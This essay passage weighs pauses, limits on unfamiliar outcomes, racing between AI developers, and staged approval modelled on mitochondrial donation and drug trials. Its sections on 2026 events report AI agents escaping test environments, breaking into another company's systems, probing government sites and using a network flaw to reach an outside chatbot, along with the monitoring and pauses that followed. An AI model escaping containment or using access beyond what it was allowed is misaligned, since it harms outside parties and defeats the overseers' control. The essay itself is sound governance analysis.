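Bostrom's models assume that somebody can choose the date. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, doubts that anybody could hold back irreversible change for centuries without something like a world government. Small local decisions about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with great difficulty. Preventing all such changes would require control over ordinary life, which is far more than the control over a few weapons needed to prevent a nuclear war.

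Ord hopes that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough. A reader in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* proposed a narrower limit, which would allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. The reply was that if people will do whatever it takes to reverse a change, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. The narrower limit would be easier to enforce, but it might forbid little besides extinction.

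Another participant gave aging as an example of a field where the same research produces both the familiar gain and the radical one. Governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's and on drugs that clear out aging cells while banning, for the next thousand years, anything that lets people live past 120. Deferral seems much more practical for expensive projects that benefit no one soon, such as sending ships to other galaxies.

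*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a society that stopped growing would think less well. In a growing economy people can gain by producing more, but without growth they can gain only at one another's expense, so they use moral arguments to claim a larger share. People also face consequences for mistakes in engineering and trade that they don't face for mistakes in philosophy. The essay concedes that the long reflection may not forbid growth, and Ord's version is clearly not meant to. The objection is therefore strongest against a strict version of the long reflection that few people defend. A milder form of the objection still applies to any society that has solved its urgent problems. One reader of the essay pointed out that many altruists form their values in response to emergencies, so people who reflect after poverty and disease have ended may come to care about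 different things.

### When deferral becomes refusal

Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. Hanson expects them to grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, say 80%, just over a fifth of people could prolong it indefinitely. If the threshold were low, a temporary majority could take an irreversible step. Ord's standard is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, but nobody can check that in advance.

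Bostrom describes how a delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the people in charge are always middle-aged and healthy, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. When those decades have passed, people of the same age have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. He fears that a short moratorium could become a "permaban" in this way.

Some past moratoriums on research ended quickly, while others lasted for years. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions, and let most of the work resume. In the United States, federal funding for IVF research required approval from the Ethics Advisory Board. The government let the board lapse after it reported in 1979, so funding stayed blocked until Congress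 removed the requirement in 1993. The biologists had a narrow safety question to settle and wanted to return to their experiments, whereas officials could avoid a controversy over embryos by leaving the IVF board unappointed.

Superintelligence looks more like the second case, because it raises much more than a technical question about safety. The October 2025 statement gives conditions for lifting its prohibition, although opponents could always deny that the public had agreed. The permanent part of the ban bill has no conditions under which it would be lifted. Anyone who believes that most of the possible value lies in unfamiliar outcomes has good reason to prefer a pause that expires unless governments openly renew it.

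Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent if a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead as of late 2026, so such a pause would be short. A strict international prohibition could last long enough for much more safety research, but he considers it the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue elsewhere.

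## Competition between restricted and unrestricted AI

A leading developer that pauses until its competitors catch up loses only its lead, but a company or state that permanently limits its AI to familiar outcomes could fall further behind an unrestricted rival every year. Its caution might then protect very little, because the rival would decide most of what happened.

### A gap that compounds

Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 20% a year with restricted AI and the other at 30% without restrictions. After t years, the slower economy's share of their combined output is

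share = 1.2^t / (1.2^t + 1.3^t)

After 20 years the slower economy has grown 38-fold and the faster one 190-fold, so the slower one has about 17% of their combined output. Its people are far richer than before, but they have lost influence. A rival with five times their output can outspend them on weapons and research.

The result depends heavily on how much the restriction slows growth. If the faster economy grows at 30% a year, the slower one would keep 46% of the total by growing at 29%, but only 3% by growing at 10%. The result also assumes that the slower economy never copies the faster one. If it adopted each new method three years after its rival, it would grow at 30% too, and its share would settle at about 31%. A restriction that allows new methods after a rival has tested them is therefore much less of a disadvantage than a permanent one, as long as the rival's tests don't harm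 everybody.

### A model of the race

Competition can also make developers loosen their own limits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

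Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

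If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
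| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more hostility between them raise the risk. Teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

If s is how strictly a developer limits outcomes, the model predicts that developers will loosen limits they would all have preferred to keep. But it assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that each team chooses only once, and that nobody can make a binding agreement. AI companies have so far released comparable models within months of one another, and coming second has still been very valuable. That reduces the pressure to cut back on safety, although the pressure would return if developers expected self-improving AI to make a short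 lead permanent.

### Change that nobody chose

Competition could carry societies away from familiar conditions even if nobody wins. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. They need people less as AI takes over these roles. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that does not. A government that protects those managers loses revenue and military strength to a less protective one, and rich companies lobby for looser rules. People end up with little control over the result, even though each step can look sensible to those who take it and no AI has to rebel. A penalty that compares each step with the one before would probably miss this change, as it would have missed the growth of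 chicken farming.

The argument requires competition to be stronger than law. Governments have often banned profitable practices, such as child labor and leaded gasoline, and the companies that wanted to continue them did not take over. Voters with capable AI advisers might also notice the drift early. However, people won those bans while governments still depended on their work and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to end.

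### When a limit costs little

A restriction might reduce growth by far less than ten percentage points. Most of what people buy is familiar, such as food, housing, medicine and help with work. A company whose AI will design a better battery but will not redesign the human brain turns away few of today's customers. If the restriction blocks one plan in 10,000, and the blocked plans are about as profitable as the rest, the loss will be negligible. The restriction matters only if a few extreme plans would bring in most of the profit.

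Buyers and regulators can also punish companies for unpredictable systems. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors controlled, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. Cruise's more cautious competitor, Waymo, kept growing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and careful ones succeed commercially. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is some evidence that a company can be fairly careful and still lead, but a leader also gains most from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Armies also buy AI, and a general who expects restricted AI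 to lose a war has little reason to value its predictability.

### Whether a cautious actor can copy its rival

In symmetric games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to AI in 2019. His strategy-stealing assumption is that people could do whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain influence over the long-term future, if they had similar resources and equally good AI. Under this assumption, people who start with 99% of the resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

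Whether this assumption holds under a limit on outcomes depends on what the limit covers. Money, energy and knowledge are useful for almost any goal, so if the limit covers only final outcomes, a country that wants familiar lives for its people can gather them in the same way as a rival with less familiar goals. It cannot do so if the limit also covers everything the AI brings about along the way. For example, if the fastest route to wealth is an economy of factories that build more factories without workers, the restricted country cannot build one. It could stay within its limit and fall behind, or create an unfamiliar society first so that it can have a familiar one later.

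Copying can also fail because protecting people takes resources. They need clean air, food and physical safety, which a rival's machines may not need. In a contest that both sides can lose, the side that fears ruin less also has an advantage. Suppose a cautious state values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and shared ruin at 0. A gamble with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruin is worth 1.8 to that state, less than the 2 it would get by conceding, so it would concede. A rival with the same capabilities that sees no value in the other side's victory would take the gamble.

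### The restriction on editing embryos

Restraint has lasted in at least one field where scientists had the tools and a reason to use them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Apart from a third child from the same project, there is no clear public evidence of any other such birth. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed them.

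The restriction on editing human embryos has been fairly easy to keep. Embryo screening already lets most couples at risk avoid passing on a serious inherited disease, so few need editing. A country gains almost nothing by being first, because an edited child takes about 20 years to grow up and a few such children would not make it richer or stronger. Editing also requires a fertility clinic, which can lose its license for breaking the rule.

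AI lacks most of these advantages. Its benefits can arrive within months, a lead can bring both revenue and military power, and thieves can copy software. Even the restriction on editing embryos may weaken as investors fund the work. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies showed some restraint in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delays,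 and estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20%.

Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it had disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing its pause. On September 12 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

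In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has since adopted. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

In November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic went further and delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei wants regulators to require 60 to 90 days. If a developer trained a frontier model every six months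 and each depended entirely on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. A company could probably bear a 14-day wait even if its competitors didn't wait, but a 90-day wait would put it far behind them within a few years.

Monitoring is easier to sustain because the delay it causes doesn't grow. Even if the 20% applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and its computing power doubled every year, the company would stay about three months behind where it would be without monitoring.

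These events suggest that companies can pause for a few weeks in a competitive market without collapsing immediately. They don't show that OpenAI's pause caused Anthropic's, since both companies had suffered incidents and faced the same public pressure. They also didn't test a limit on outcomes, because the companies paused when they doubted they could contain their models and resumed once they had better controls. A permanent limit would give customers far longer to leave. InfoQ quotes one user who reacted to Anthropic's delay by hoping that Google would crush the company, though a few angry comments are weak evidence of what most customers will do.

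### What would make a shared limit enforceable

Developers say they want rules that bind their rivals too. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A private agreement between companies to slow down is legally risky. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown.

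A national law could solve that problem, but foreign rivals would remain. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, though Condon reports that Trump also ruled out "putting on brakes". Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

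Verification is easiest for hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments could track the chips and inspect the large data centers that use them. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this control. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then in a decade a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about ten.

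A limit on outcomes is also much harder to inspect than a pause. An inspector can see whether a training run has stopped. To check a familiarity penalty, she would have to know which plans the AI had considered, how it had scored them, and whether anyone had since lowered the penalty. Few governments would allow that kind of access to a military system. The race model also suggests that inspections revealing each side's capability could tempt the sides to cut safety. Inspectors might do better to report on precautions and keep what they learn about capability secret.

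Past treaties show how much the details matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret weapons program. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and every country eventually did. A treaty on AI could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused inspection. But the Montreal Protocol also succeeded because companies found good substitutes for the chemicals. Governments would be more likely to accept restricted AI as a substitute if it still provided most of the cures and growth they wanted, and if the treaty had a way to approve new things later.

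## Mitochondrial donation and drug trials: approving new outcomes in stages

One way to allow new things later is to approve them in stages, each larger than the last and dependent on evidence from the one before. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades, and Britain did something similar with mitochondrial donation, a technique that gives a child DNA from three people.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

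Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have 37 genes, separate from the 20,000 or so in the cell's nucleus. Children inherit these 37 genes only from their mothers, and faults in them can cause blindness or fatal heart disease. In *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in 5,000 babies is born with such a disease.

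If only some of a woman's mitochondrial DNA carries the fault, doctors can test her embryos and choose one with a low share of faulty DNA. This rarely helps a woman whose mitochondrial DNA is all or nearly all faulty. For these women, a team in Newcastle uses pronuclear transfer. Embryologists fertilize one egg from the mother and one from a healthy donor. Between 8 and 13 hours later, they remove the chromosomes from the donor's egg and replace them with the parents' chromosomes from the mother's egg.

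The transfer usually carries over a few of the mother's mitochondria. In about a fifth of the stem-cell lines that researchers grew from embryos made this way, the mother's mitochondrial DNA later completely replaced the donor's, and nobody knows why. When doctors used a similar technique to treat infertility, 40% to 60% of the mitochondrial DNA in one of the six babies was the mother's. Laboratory work could reduce this risk but not rule it out, so somebody eventually had to decide whether to try the technique on patients.

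British law banned genetic changes to embryos for treatment, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), convened a scientific panel that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that mitochondrial donation was unsafe, and each time it asked for more experiments. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, concluded that families could ethically use the technique if research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective.

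The HFEA also consulted the public in 2012, through a survey, open meetings, a questionnaire, and workshops where people discussed the subject at length with specialists. It found broad support, provided that the technique was safe enough and well regulated. Two years later the health department asked for comments on draft rules, and most respondents opposed them. The contrast shows how much the result of a consultation depends on who takes part, since the people who answer such a request are not a representative sample of the public.

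In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the rules by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Clinics still needed a license from the HFEA, which waited for a fourth scientific review before licensing the Newcastle clinic in 2017. According to Scientific American, that clinic is still the only one with a license. A committee also reviews each patient separately and approves treatment only where the family has no other option. By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients.

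### What doctors have learned from eight children

Eight of 22 women who started the procedure became pregnant, and by July 2025 seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the mother's faulty DNA was found in five of the newborns. In the other three, it made up 5% to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the blood, well below the level likely to cause disease. All eight were developing normally.

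One child had brief epileptic jerks that stopped without treatment. Another had too much fat in the blood and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. Doctors can't tell whether the technique caused either child's problems, since IVF itself slightly raises the risk of heart defects and the second child's mother had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy. In response, they added a heart examination at three to six months for every child born this way.

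Eight healthy children are weak evidence that the risk of mitochondrial disease is low. If the true chance were 31%, all eight would still escape it about one time in 20. Five of the eight have mothers with DNA faults that cause a form of blindness that usually begins in early adulthood. The children's low levels of faulty DNA are a good reason to expect that they will keep their sight, but nobody can confirm this for perhaps 20 years. Doctors have tested only blood and urine, and the levels there may not match those in the heart or the brain.

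The evidence was slow to become public. A newspaper revealed in 2023 that up to five children had been born, and medical details followed two years later. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* reports that the children were then between five months and just over two years old. Privacy is a reasonable concern with so few families, but the delay also kept the evidence from other countries that were deciding whether to allow the technique.

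Britain could have taken a smaller first step. In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended that any first trials use only male embryos. Men don't pass on their mitochondria, so a mistake would end with the boys. Four of the British children are girls, who could pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. A boys-only rule would have made the change reversible within a generation, but it would also have denied some women their only chance of a child, because some attempts produced just one or two usable embryos and others none. American patients got neither version, because in December 2015 Congress had stopped the FDA from considering applications for such trials.

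### Drug trials and the case of aducanumab

New drugs reach more people at each phase of testing. The percentages below come from an analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020 by the industry group BIO and two data companies.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main question | Drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses are safe? | 52% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | 29% |
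| III | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | 58% |
| Review | No new patients | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the percentages shows that only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market, though all of those entering had looked promising in the laboratory, and often in animals. Companies keep watching for rare harms after approval, a stage called phase IV.

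Even the first phase can go badly wrong. In London in 2006, six healthy men received a new antibody called TGN1412 within about an hour and a half of one another, at a dose far below what monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The trial was small enough, but the researchers treated the men too close together to learn from the first man's reaction before treating the sixth. Regulators afterwards advised researchers to give a risky new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating others.

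Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, shows how the later stages can fail. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large phase III trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. When it examined data that had come in later, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on the placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. There was no benefit in the other trial. In November 2020 ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the evidence did not show the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

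The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, through a route called accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug based on a measurement that is likely to predict benefit, as long as the company then tests whether the drug actually helps patients. For aducanumab, the measurement was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The drug clearly removed amyloid, but it also caused swelling in the brain in about a third of patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest over the approval.

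Biogen at first charged $56,000 a year for the drug. Medicare refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, so few patients ever took it. Biogen had until 2030 to finish the confirming trial, but in January 2024 it ended the trial and discontinued the drug, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. The FDA had never withdrawn its approval.

Accelerated approval partly reverses the usual order of staged approval, because sales widen before the decisive evidence arrives. This can be worth the risk for a fatal disease, but aducanumab needed both a good proxy and a meaningful deadline for confirming its benefit, and the nine years allowed was a long time to sell a drug on a proxy. A second institution limited the damage because it could refuse to follow the regulator's decision.

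### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real customers, in small numbers and for a limited time, while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 reached testing. About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group moved toward a wider launch. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later estimated that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than similar companies outside it.

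These results mostly show that the sandbox is good for companies. A 90% success rate might mean that the regulator chose well and fixed problems early, or that it rarely said no. By comparison, about seven in ten drugs don't get past Phase II trials. To judge whether sandboxes protect customers, somebody would have to compare later complaints and losses at participating companies with those at other companies.

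The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI. Regulators can suspend a test if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce, and companies stay liable for any harm they cause. The deadline was August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed it to 2027. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its pilot in April 2025. Most of Europe has no results yet.

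### An exception to a familiarity penalty

Suppose that an AI with a familiarity penalty finds a way to run an economy with hardly any paid work, and many people like the idea. Its developers could let it proceed by lowering λ, the weight on distance, but that would weaken the penalty on every other change too. They could instead stop counting this one change toward the distance, in one place and for a fixed period, and leave the rest of the penalty as it was. Armstrong's suggestion that people tell an AI which features it may change works in much the same way.

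In Newcastle, the clinic proposes an exception by applying to a committee at the HFEA, which decides within limits set by Parliament. An AI could do much of the research for a proposal. But if it also chose which exceptions to seek and argued for them, it would be searching for whatever persuades the committee, and people would learn little from the committee's approvals. It seems safer for the people who would live with the change to propose it. McFarland and colleagues report that the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided, but that might reflect a careful clinic or a lenient committee, so the approval rate is not a sufficient check on the committee.

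The first trial should be small and easy to undo. One town of volunteers could live on payments from automated businesses for five years, with a guaranteed right to return to their old jobs. Before the trial starts, the committee would publish which results would justify a larger one. These could include that health and schooling do not get worse, that few residents leave, and that critics with different moral views, some chosen by opponents of the plan, find less to object to than they expected. Someone other than the AI should collect the evidence and question the people who left as well as those who stayed.

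The permission would lapse after five years unless the committee renewed it. Aducanumab, by contrast, stayed on sale by default while the evidence was pending. The committee would also set limits in advance, such as a certain rise in suicides or debt, that would end the trial early. Drug trials commonly give the decision to stop early to an independent board that can see the results while the company can't.

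### A rule that tightens after harm

For small decisions that an AI makes many times a day, a committee is too slow. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a simple rule that adjusts a limit automatically. Let d be the greatest distance from familiar conditions that the AI may go at the moment. After each step, people measure the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit changes to

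new d = d + η × (ε − harm)

Epsilon (ε) is the average harm people will tolerate, and eta (η) sets how fast the limit moves. If ε = 0.05, η = 2 and the limit starts at 10, each harmless step raises it by 0.1 and the worst possible step lowers it by 1.9.

| Steps | Harm at each step | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 21 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 22–40 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| 42–50 | 0 | 12.0 |

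The average harm over the 50 steps is 1.5/50, or 3%, which is under the target. The guarantee comes from adding up all the changes. After T steps,

average harm = ε + (first d − latest d)/(η × T)

If d cannot fall indefinitely, the last term shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the long-run average harm is at most ε. To prove that d stops falling, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe limit, one for which harm averages no more than ε over any K steps taken at or below it. With a safe limit of 2 and K = 1, the average harm under their formula is at most 15% after 50 steps and 5.5% after 1,000. The proof requires no model of the world and holds even if an opponent chooses the events.

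In a simulation with recorded pedestrian movements, a robot used the rule to decide how much room to give people. It reached its goal faster than with an earlier method and avoided collisions as long as η was high enough, but with η near zero it adapted too slowly and hit people. Overman and Bayati's penalty for language-model agents adjusts itself in a broadly similar way.

The rule suits harms that are frequent, visible and limited in size, such as late deliveries or wrong bills. *Conformal Decision Theory* requires the decision-maker to see the outcome of each step. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the rule to groups of robots, assumes that the outcome is seen one step later. If each harm took 200 steps to appear, the limit in the example would climb from 10 to 30 before the first harm appeared. A harm that nobody records counts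 as zero, so a rule based on complaints from British voters in 1750 would have kept loosening the limits on the slave trade.

The guarantee doesn't protect against a single irreversible disaster. If an AI killed everybody at the last of 1,000 steps and did no other harm, the average would be 0.1%, a fiftieth of the target, and the limit would fall by 1.9 only after everybody was dead. Lowering ε doesn't solve this. If ε were zero, the limit could never rise, so the rule couldn't approve anything new. If ε is above zero, the limit keeps rising until something goes wrong, so the rule identifies unsafe steps only after they cause harm. Irreversible steps need a fixed boundary that good results alone can't move, and changing it should take a separate decision, like the one Parliament made.

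### Staged review of AI models

AI companies now release their models in stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes the system OpenAI described on November 18. A model moves from research to employee use and then to public release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet meet its standards.

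During research, the model works without live internet access. Before employees can use it, testers check whether it tries to get around safety restrictions and how it behaves on replayed records of real programming work. Before release, outside groups test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alarms from the employee stage. The Japanese article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the company's safety advisory group can examine these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

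The same account describes the escape that led to the September pause. An agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. In response, OpenAI now pauses work automatically if a model reaches the internet.

The employee stage differs from a phase I trial because the model can reach the company's source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. This stage involves fewer people than public release, but the number of users is a poor measure of how big a step is when the danger comes from the model rather than its users.

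OpenAI is also judging its own product. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run, but it described full safety cases as an aspiration. In November it began letting four outside organizations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The MONITOR Act would give the decision to the US government. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The online publication Transformer reported the next day that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that a regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. The bill has not become law. The power to block matters because evaluation alone may not delay a release. The Institute for Security and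 Technology (2026) criticized another proposed framework under which a federal body had to evaluate each model before release but could not stop it, and developers could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator could therefore fail to finish before a model was released. Under the HFEA's system, the patient has to wait if the decision is late.

All these reviews assess whether a model is safe to use, but none assesses whether people would want the world its use might bring about. For example, a model could behave perfectly at every stage and still put most call centers out of business within two years of its release.

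### Testing a society instead of a patient

A trial tests a sample of people, but many of the disputed outcomes are changes to whole societies. If 10,000 people in a country of 50 million took a drug that stopped aging, doctors would learn whether they stayed healthy. They would not learn how widespread use would change pensions, careers or the number of children, because one person in 5,000 is too few to affect these. The town without wages has the same weakness as a test. Its residents could still move to a place with jobs, and their votes would still count in a country whose government depended on other people's taxes.

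Testing a change on larger groups helps up to a point. Governments could introduce it region by region, in random order, much as the Kenyan cash trial assigned whole villages. But comparisons between regions leave out effects shared by the whole country, as the studies of Chinese imports did. If every country adopted an economy without wages, there would be no control group to show how the same decades would have gone with wages.

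Late effects are a problem even for ordinary drugs. From the 1940s, doctors gave millions of pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriage. A controlled trial in 1953 found that it didn't work, but doctors went on prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, by then in their teens and early twenties. No trial that ended at birth could have found this. Changes in upbringing or in who holds power may take just as long to show their effects, and a trial that waited for them would last a generation. The best available substitute is to keep monitoring the effects after approval and to keep the old arrangements in working order so that people can return to them.

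Finally, approved changes can add up. If a committee allows up to 2 units of change at a time, measured from whatever is normal that year, 20 approvals can take a society 40 units from where it began, although nobody proposed a change that large. The changes also interact, and no one could run a trial of each of the 190 pairs that 20 changes form. A second limit, measured from a fixed date, would partly address these problems. For example, approvals could stop once the total reached 10 units, until the public had considered all the changes together and voted on whether to continue. Britain's rules contain something close to this. The HFEA can approve mitochondrial donation for one patient after another, but Parliament would have to vote again before the HFEA could permit editing the genes in the nucleus.
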